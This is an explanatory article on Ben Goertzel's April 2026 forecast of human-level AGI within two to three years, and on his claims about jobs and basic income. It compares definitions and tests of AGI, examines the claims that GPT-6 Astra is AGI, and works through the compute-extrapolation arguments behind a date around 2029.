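# Ben Goertzel's April 2026 forecast of human-level AGI within two to three years

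## What Goertzel said in April 2026

Ben Goertzel is an American computer scientist who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across domains instead of doing only the tasks it was built or trained for. In April 2026 he told Rachel Wells, who writes and podcasts about careers, that human-level AGI could arrive within two to three years, which gives a forecast window of April 2028 to April 2029. He also said that most human jobs would become obsolete once it existed, and he favoured a universal basic income.

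The forecast concerns human-level AGI, meaning AGI whose general abilities match a person's, though definitions differ. Angelo (2026), in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, used a common short definition of AGI as technology that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. By September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were saying that AGI was already here. Neither specified a definition or a test, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads. Superintelligence goes further and means AI far more capable than any human.

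Goertzel does not expect a large language model (LLM) to become AGI by itself. An LLM, the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a post recruiting for his newest venture, Goertzel wrote that most people in AGI research understood from the day ChatGPT launched that it "was not an AGI architecture". His forecast is therefore about AI research as a whole, and it could be right even if the next few chatbots don't reach human level.

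Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026), published the same month as the interview, describes it as a government payment to offset lost wages that people often propose as a partial answer to mass unemployment caused by AI.

### The interview and its coverage

Goertzel spoke to Wells on "Work 2.0: The Podcast", in a 28-minute episode, the show's 22nd, listed with the date 20 April 2026. The podcast is Wells's own, though retellings often call it a Forbes podcast. Podstatus' *Work 2.0* (2026), an entry in a podcast-tracking service, lists her as the copyright holder and careers, money and AI as the subject. Wells wrote up the interview on the Forbes site, where she is a contributor, an outside writer who publishes there.

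Much of what circulates is a retelling of that article. AI Domain News' *AI Will Kill Your Job in 3 Years*, a blog post drafted with help from AI tools and reviewed by a human editor, summarises the Forbes piece and quotes Goertzel second-hand from it. The post contains at least one factual error, crediting Goertzel with coining the term AGI. Its headline also turns his forecast about technology into a date for losing one's job, which the post's own text does not report him as saying.

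Two other sources are better evidence of Goertzel's views, though not of the exact words he used with Wells. In June 2026 he argued for two hours with Liron Shapira, a podcast host who is much more pessimistic about AI, and Shapira published the transcript in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel also set out his thinking on work in an opinion piece for Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Both sources agree in substance with the account of the April interview but are more careful.

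### The date, the jobs and the income

Goertzel gave Wells a forecast about technology, a conditional claim about work and a policy he would like to see. A reader could accept any one of these without the others. Human-level AGI could arrive in 2040 and still displace most workers, or it could arrive in 2028 and displace few of them for a decade. Plenty of people also want a basic income for reasons unrelated to AGI.

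AI Domain News reports that Goertzel believes "fully independent, human-level" AI is two to three years away. The post gives no probability and no test for whether the milestone has been reached. Two months later he gave Shapira a wider range, saying that AGI might come in 2027 or slip to something like 2032, and later in the conversation he agreed that 2029 was still a good estimate. A system that appeared in November 2029 would miss the window he gave Wells but fit what he told Shapira, so it makes sense to treat the April figure as the middle of a range and not as a deadline.

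AI Domain News quotes Goertzel as saying that "the vast majority of human jobs become obsolete" once human-level AGI exists. He did not expect this to happen overnight. He reportedly described a transitional period after the first breakthrough and compared it with generative AI, which reached the mainstream in 2022 but took organisations time to adopt at scale. On this account, the two to three years cover only the arrival of AGI, and he does not seem to have said how long the upheaval at work would take after that.

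In his opinion piece, *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, Goertzel treated that period as the dangerous part. He warned of a "lost generation" of people in mid-career who lose their work before they can train for anything else, and of worse consequences in poorer countries, where safety nets are weaker. He also wrote that many roles will change rather than disappear. In medicine, for example, AI analyses the patient data while people provide the direct care that patients want. This is milder than "the vast majority", though the two statements may describe different stages, since the opinion piece is mostly about AI that already exists or soon will.

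Goertzel's views on superintelligence make the comparison with generative AI harder to accept. He told Shapira to expect a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI, and said the only reason he did not expect it within a week was that such a system might be cautious about altering its own machinery. Combined with the April forecast, this timing puts superintelligence between October 2028 and April 2030. Employers would still be working out what to do with human-level AGI when something far more capable appeared. After 2022, by contrast, firms were adopting tools that improved quickly but stayed well short of their staff in most respects. If he is right about how quickly superintelligence would follow, the transition could be much shorter, or at least much stranger, than his analogy suggests.

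AI Domain News reports that Goertzel advocated a UBI and decentralised access to the wealth that AI generates, so that a few owners of the technology would not keep most of the gains. In the opinion piece, he called more vaguely for "safety nets, basic sustenance, and universal AI access", which a government could provide in kind or through existing welfare payments, without paying everyone a basic income. Neither text specifies how large the payment would be or who would fund it. In both, he treats the end of compulsory work as desirable in itself. He called it "a feature, not a bug" in the opinion piece and listed what people might do instead: art, learning, exploration, closer relationships and spiritual life. He sees a basic income partly as compensation for the loss of work and partly as a means to a life he thinks is better than employment.

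He also advised workers to build strong relationships, learn to communicate well, and be ready to move quickly into work such as nursing or teaching, where people still value a human touch. He said they should become comfortable with who they are apart from their jobs.

### Goertzel's career

Goertzel was born in Rio de Janeiro in 1966, left high school for college after the tenth grade, and received a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1990. He told Shapira that he chose mathematics because the AI of the time bored him. The field had settled on expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules, and he thought mathematics would stay useful whatever he did later. In the late 1990s he was part of a small online community that argued about machine intelligence beyond the human level, well before the subject was respectable, and he founded an AI company, Webmind.

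Goertzel did a good deal to spread the term AGI, though he did not invent it. In 2005 he published a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, which he says "put that name on the map". Info-Tech Research Group, introducing him on its podcast, made the more modest claim that he helped popularise the term, and noted that he has organised the annual conference on AGI for more than fifteen years. His main technical project for much of that time was OpenCog, an open-source framework first released in 2008, in which several kinds of AI program work on one shared store of knowledge. He told UX Magazine that its successor is Hyperon, the system his team is building now.

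The public knows Goertzel better for Sophia, a humanoid robot with a woman's face built by Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company where he was chief scientist. Sophia toured conferences and television studios from 2016 and received Saudi citizenship in 2017. Its software combined scripted speech, a chat system and OpenCog. Many AI researchers regarded Sophia as a publicity stunt, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, called it "complete bullshit". This has no direct bearing on when AGI will arrive, but it does show that Goertzel has worked close to the line between AI research and showmanship, and readers may fairly remember that when one of his forecasts makes headlines.

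In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers so that no single company controls it. The project raised money by selling a token, a digital unit that buyers can spend on the network or trade for money. In 2024 SingularityNET and two other blockchain projects merged their tokens into one, ASI, under the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. A press release on RoboticsTomorrow's *Democratising AI for good* page names Goertzel as the alliance's chief executive and announces more than $1 million in grants for developers working towards AGI. In June 2026 Shapira put the token's total market value at $541 million. When Shapira teased him about moving from a token named AGI to one named ASI, Goertzel replied that "hype goes faster than technology".

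### His stake in the forecast

Goertzel leads and raises money for organisations that aim to build AGI. The newest is OpenBGI (for "beneficial general intelligence"), which he is setting up with a for-profit arm and a non-profit arm. It is meant to build on Hyperon and run largely on a blockchain that the alliance plans to launch around the end of 2026. He told Shapira that a professional might pay, say, $500 a month for an AI system that helps with coding, research or business strategy. The network would convert the dollars into ASI tokens, which the AI agents doing the work would also use to pay one another. The alliance already pays outside developers from a reserve of tokens that it set aside at the first sale. Demand for the token therefore affects the research budget, and a widespread belief that AGI is close and that his group has a serious chance of building it would help demand.

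So he gains if people believe the forecast, whether or not it comes true. That is a good reason to want evidence for the date from people who do not share his position, but not much reason to conclude that he is wrong or insincere. He held similar views long before he had a token to sell. Around 2007 he was giving talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". It seems more likely that he went into the business because he thought AGI was within reach than that the business led him to think so. Even so, people who spend their careers building AGI are mostly people who already thought it feasible, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

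The interest also matters more for some of his claims than for others. He takes his date largely from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* projected human-level AI by 2029 from the growth of computing power. Goertzel told Shapira that the projection is consistent with either route to AGI, scaling up LLMs or combining them with other methods, so the date could hold even if Hyperon failed. The interest matters more for his opinion that LLMs need those other methods, because his organisations build them, and for his preference for spreading the gains of AI through decentralised systems, which is close to what SingularityNET offers.

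Goertzel has the most at stake in his claim that he can reach human-level AGI first. Shapira asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's AI research, and Goertzel said he would, because "I can get there before these guys", meaning the big technology companies and the Chinese government. He said in the same conversation that he does not aim to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He is counting on volunteer programmers and on software that can borrow the processors in other people's phones and laptops.

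## What counts as human-level AGI

Goertzel gave Wells no test for human-level AGI, so whether his forecast comes true depends on the definition used. The research firm Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, applied a definition it had published in August 2025 and concluded that AGI arrived in September 2026, nineteen months before Goertzel's forecast window opens. By the definition that OpenAI adopted in 2018, AGI could still not exist when the window closes in April 2029.

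### Where the term came from

In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a little-noticed 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference while he was a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that would match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could take the place of human intelligence in almost any kind of operation.

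The term caught on a few years later. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book on AI that could handle a wide range of problems, and Goertzel was considering calling such systems "real AI" or "strong AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing that Gubrud had already used it. Goertzel and Pennachin made it the title of the book, which IBM dates to 2007 rather than 2005. They wanted a name that would distinguish their subject from the machine learning of the time, in which each program learned a single task. The term is loose, which is more of a problem in a dated forecast than in the name of a field.

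### Goertzel's definition

In the book, Goertzel defined AGI as AI with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones it did not know about when it was built. The definition emphasizes learning, so a system could know very little at first and still qualify if it could learn what it needed. Kahn objects, with good reason, that the definition doesn't specify what degree is reasonable or which problems count.

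Goertzel also proposed a more concrete test, which the AGI Society lists as the Robot Student Test. To pass, a machine must enrol at a university, take the same classes as the human students and earn a degree. Universities already decide who gets a degree, so nobody has to invent a marking scheme. But the test is demanding only if the machine has to learn the material during the course. A language model already trained on every textbook could pass many exams without learning anything at university.

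### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The test is how well a system does this work compared with the people who do it now, regardless of how the system acquired its skills.

A machine with the mind of a bright school-leaver, able to learn any trade but not yet trained in one, would meet Goertzel's definition but not OpenAI's, because it could not yet outperform anyone at a job. A set of AI agents, each trained for one existing occupation, would meet OpenAI's definition if together they outperformed people at most paid work. They would still not meet Goertzel's if they could not learn a newly invented occupation.

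The charter's wording is also ambiguous. "Most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and the threshold changes if physical work counts. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what is economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A change in wages could therefore move the threshold without a change in the technology.

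### DeepMind's levels

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale that rates how well a system performs and, separately, whether it is narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a general system has to reach the required standard on most tasks. The examples below come from that paper, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

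| Level | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Chatbots of about 2024 (general) |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, the voice assistant (narrow) |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker (narrow) |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go (narrow) |
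| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (narrow) |

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues treated physical abilities as adding to a system's generality but did not require them. They also graded autonomy separately. So a system that matched the median professional at most mental work, but needed a person to approve each step, would count as a "Competent AGI". It would not meet OpenAI's definition, because it would be neither highly autonomous nor better than people at that work.

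The scale has drawn criticism for treating generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered. In March 2026, DeepMind researchers, Legg among them, published a new framework built on ten mental faculties, such as memory, learning and social understanding. According to Kahn, they suggest that an AGI should at least match the median person on all ten. Requiring all is much stricter than requiring most, so a system with superb reasoning but poor long-term memory could be a Competent AGI on the 2023 scale and fail the 2026 framework.

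### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet at the end of 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in the bet. The two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

They expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks:

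- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

Two of the tasks require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description. The other four are at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-standard books, writing Oscar-standard screenplays, making Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check.

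A panel of judges will decide the bet. They can allow some tailoring of a system to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but ten completely separate systems would not count. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

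Only six of the bet's tasks are within reach of ordinary adults and professionals, so a score of eight requires at least two of the hardest four. Almost no human could pass, and a Competent AGI in DeepMind's sense would also fail, which makes the bet an odd test of whether machines have reached human level. Yet a system could win the bet for Brundage with its novels and screenplays and still fall short of OpenAI's definition because it couldn't run a company's payroll. The bet's deadline is about four months before Goertzel's forecast window opens.

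None of these tests, except perhaps OpenAI's, requires a machine to perform a physical task. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes an older proposal that does, the "coffee test" often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. A chatbot without a robot body could not attempt this task, which most teenagers could do.

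### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Speaking for himself, he said "I do think we're there". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He cared about whether a system could learn from its user and adapt, and considered it a detail whether it stored what it learned in the neural network or in written notes.

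Three days after the release, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra and promised more Nvidia chips. He had already said "I think we've achieved AGI" in March, months before Astra came out, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, though perhaps not for long. Later in the conversation, he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

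The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. Goertzel, who leads the society, has a motive to doubt that a competitor has reached AGI first. The main figures, however, come from OpenAI and ARC Prize, which produces the ARC-AGI tests.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of these tests, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%, as eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reported, while human testers solved every game. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models.

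ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with notes alone and 99.9% with the adapter. At the "low" setting, the gap was wider, at 17.5% and 98.0%.

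Astra could evidently work out the games, but in the standard setup it lost most of its marks by losing track of what it had worked out. Which score deserves more weight is debatable. People remember their last move without writing it down, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with a human player, but ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The human players were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

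ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test only a small part of that. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which ordinary life mostly lacks.

Astra's other results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that most mathematicians can't solve, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. According to eChai Ventures, this benchmark belongs to Zapier, a company that sells software for automating office work, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.8% on it.

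The society considered these results alongside older proposals for testing general intelligence and concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Many of the proposals have no Astra result. The society cited evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

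The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other models. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check.

### Whether Astra meets the definitions

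The public evidence does not show that Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work ought to score much higher than 41.4% on automating office tasks, and Astra has no body to do the large share of paid work that is physical. The benchmarks don't compare Astra directly with employees, so they can't settle the matter alone, but Brockman and Huang offered no stronger evidence. Bauschard (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* the day after the launch and concluded that Astra was "proto-AGI", partly because the evidence did not show superiority at most economically valuable work.

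On DeepMind's 2023 scale, Astra is probably a Competent AGI. It is clearly well above an unskilled person and probably matches the median skilled adult at a wide range of computer work. Confirming this would require comparing it with skilled adults on an agreed list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the scale needs more detail on how scores translate into levels, so two careful judges could place Astra differently. Under DeepMind's stricter 2026 framework, a weakness in any one of the ten faculties would rule it out.

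Astra has not passed the Marcus–Brundage test. On launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may already be out of date. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to the video-game task, although the judges might want richer games. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the proof-checking task, for which Marcus and Brundage suggested a standard of 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. If the proof holds up, the judges could also count it as a Nobel-standard discovery, provided they accept mathematics as science and allow results from a different OpenAI model. Even if the judges counted all three tasks, AI would have only three of the eight successes that Brundage needs.

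### Whether the term is too vague to forecast

Some critics think these disagreements make it pointless to ask what counts as AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argued that the term has no precise meaning, refers to no particular technology, and mainly suits the people raising money to build it. Johnson denied that Astra was AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it against. She also questioned one of OpenAI's descriptions of AGI, AI that is "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, and smarter at what. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales agreed, but added that the term means a good deal to a company that needs to keep raising funds. Investors seem less impressed, since Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*,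 set out to explain why the market did not care about Huang's announcement.

The usual answer to this vagueness is to write down a test in advance. Marcus and Brundage disagree sharply about the pace of AI, but they agreed on tasks, a deadline and a way of choosing judges. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines a score. It divides human intelligence into ten areas, gives each a weight of 10%, and sets the target at the abilities of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. The weights are debatable, but a forecast that an AI system will score 95% by April 2029 would be clear.

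Forrester's verdict on Astra illustrates this approach and its limits. Its analysts defined four stages of AGI more than a year before Astra appeared, so they couldn't have written the definitions to fit the model. But the lowest stage, "competent AGI", only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would hardly call general. Astra barely met even this standard. Forrester judged it strong at building its own tools and weak at collaboration, and noted that it doesn't retain what it learns after a session ends.

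A test can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. Kahn recounts that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits can be verified, but a company might earn that much from a very popular product of modest intelligence, or lose money on a highly intelligent system. Benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that people who say AGI is already here mistake high scores, which developers can often game, for the flexibility to cope with the real world.

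The critics are right that "AGI within two to three years" is too vague to check. But a forecast that specifies a written test can be checked, so this vagueness doesn't show that AGI is impossible to forecast. People can then argue about whether the test measures something that matters.

### Goertzel's own view of Astra

Goertzel does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks Astra is AGI. The closest evidence is his view of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro. In August 2025 he called it "a remarkable technical achievement" and said he found it useful for formatting research papers, but TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI* reports that he did not accept it as AGI. In June 2026 he told Shapira that AGI was still in the future.

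Astra gets a mixed result under Goertzel's own definition. It learned games it had never seen, which is the kind of thing he meant by solving new problems. But it does not keep what it learns, and he says language models lack lasting learning. No one knows whether it has a reasonable degree of self-understanding.

Goertzel's comments to Wells about jobs better indicate the milestone he means. Human-level AGI could make most jobs obsolete only if the standard for it is high. An AGI that barely meets Forrester's lowest standard already exists, and most people still have work. Much of his claim about jobs follows almost directly from OpenAI's definition, because a system that outperforms people at most valuable work is a serious competitor for most jobs. That definition also makes his date harder to meet. It would be unfair to count his date as correct because of a system like Astra and then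 judge his prediction about jobs by a far more capable one.

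## Why he expects it around 2029

Goertzel explained his date to Shapira over about twenty minutes of conversation. Put in order, his reasons come to three premises:

1. The computing power available for AI is approaching that of the human brain, roughly on the schedule that Ray Kurzweil projected in 2005.
2. Companies and governments now put money and people into AI on the scale that building AGI requires.
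3. AI researchers already have the software ideas that AGI needs, and have to combine them in the right way.

From these three premises he concludes that human-level AGI will probably arrive around 2029, give or take a few years. He also has to assume that combining the ideas won't take long, because even if all three premises are true, that step could take twenty years.

He gave an earlier version of the argument in March 2024. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reports that he cited "three lines of converging evidence": Kurzweil's projection, the rapid improvement of LLMs and his own work on Hyperon. He added that he "could be wrong" and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) objects that the first two are the same argument, since both extend a recent run of exponential growth.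 The 2026 version avoids this objection by treating money and software as separate conditions.

### Kurzweil's extrapolation

Kurzweil estimated how much computing the brain does, projected the historical fall in the price of computing forward to when a cheap machine could do as much, and allowed some time for software. He explained his calculations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

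He estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Modelling every neuron and connection would take about 1,000 times as many, or 10¹⁹. He got the higher figure by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal.

Ray Kurzweil measured the price of computing by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

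Kurzweil also had a theory of why the doublings were speeding up. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources people devote to computing. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate that depends on both computing power and resources:

dW/dt = c × N × V

If N stayed constant, computing power would double at regular intervals. Because N also grows exponentially, the intervals get shorter.

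The curve Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines reaches the computing power of one human brain for $1,000 around 2023, which left about six years to develop the software by 2029. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, so he thought understanding of the brain would also grow exponentially and computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this progress into years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

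Critics also doubt the general rule behind the curve. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* faults Kurzweil for seeming to pick examples that fit and leave out the many technologies that don't. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* points out that airliners are no faster than they were fifty years ago. These are good reasons not to trust exponential growth as a law of history, but they are less damaging to a forecast about computing, where the trend has lasted for a century.

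### How long a shortfall lasts

The hardware part of the argument comes down to one formula:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(shortfall)

The shortfall is the computing power required divided by the computing power available, and log₂ of the shortfall is the number of doublings needed to close it. An 8-fold shortfall takes three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), or six years if computing power doubles every two years.

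Kurzweil's case works the same way. On his curve, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second in 2005, about 1/200,000 of what was needed. Closing that gap takes between 17 and 18 doublings, and on his curve they take 18 years, about one a year.

The formula also shows how much a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power would change the date. If the brain needs 100 times more computing power than Kurzweil assumed, hardware must double another 6.6 times, which adds about 13 years at one doubling every two years. People who defend this kind of extrapolation can fairly say that a hundredfold error delays the result by little more than a decade, but that is a very large error for a forecast of "two to three years".

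### Whether computing power has reached the brain's

The most thorough survey of the question is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for a grant-making foundation after he consulted more than 30 experts. It compares several ways of making the estimate. One models the brain's mechanisms. Another takes the computing power AI already uses to imitate part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third calculates the most computing that physics would allow on the brain's energy supply.

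Carlsmith found it plausible that matching the brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ is towards the top of the plausible range, which helps Goertzel. But the range covers a factor of 10,000, or 27 years of progress if hardware performance doubles every two years, which is too wide to yield a date as precise as 2029.

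By most of these estimates, the hardware has existed for years. Carlsmith noted that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 40 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Cheaper machines had fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. Nvidia's V100 chip, which cost roughly $10,000, performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 10¹³ per $1,000, about a hundredth of what his curve gives for 2020. A large company can make up the difference by buying more chips, so this delay affects the cost of running AGI more than its arrival date.

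If adequate hardware existed by 2020, something else must be delaying AGI. Carlsmith warned that the right software might be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computing than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition program, uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

A shortage of computing power for training doesn't seem to explain the delay either. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A model near that ceiling would have used almost 100 times as much computing as a thirty-year-old person. The comparison leaves out what evolution built into the brain and depends on Carlsmith's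 uncertain estimate of the brain's speed, but it suggests that people learn far more from the same amount of computing, which is a difference in software.

### What better software does to the arithmetic

Kurzweil expected software to improve more slowly than hardware, though at an accelerating rate, according to a reply to critics reproduced in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. In AI, however, better training methods seem to have reduced the computing needed for a given result faster than chips have become cheaper.

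Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by using scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They used families of models that shared a training recipe to estimate how much ability rises with computing power alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods, and concluded that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a factor of 100 takes about 2.6 years (log(100) ÷ log(6)) instead of 13.

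Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier figure of threefold a year and calculates 16- to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025. A reader on the LessWrong forum objected that the high figures come mainly from a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, which later models could easily match using less computing power.

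| What improves | Gain per year | Years to make up a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, doubling every two years | 1.4-fold | 13.3 |
| Hardware, doubling every year | 2-fold | 6.6 |
| Algorithms, earlier estimate cited by MIRI | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Algorithms, central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Algorithms, top of their range | 50-fold | 1.2 |

The bottom of Ho and colleagues' range is a factor of one, which would mean algorithms had not improved at all. The range is wide because they could measure the effect of computing power in only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the results were quite different.

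Ho and colleagues also made the doubtful assumption, without the data to check it, that better methods help small and large training runs equally. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, has a bigger advantage over the networks it replaced as models grow. If many improvements are like this, some of the progress credited to algorithms also required bigger computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but guesses that the effect is small when progress is measured the way AI companies measure their own.

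Small-scale experiments show slower gains. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these give a 44-fold gain in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage, so it left out the later training that produced models able to reason at length.

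Evidence from inside a leading company supports the view that software matters more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see training data that outsiders have to estimate. But Kaplan also wrote that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research. Goertzel similarly told Shapira that researchers probably need large-scale computing just to run the experiments that lead to better learning algorithms.

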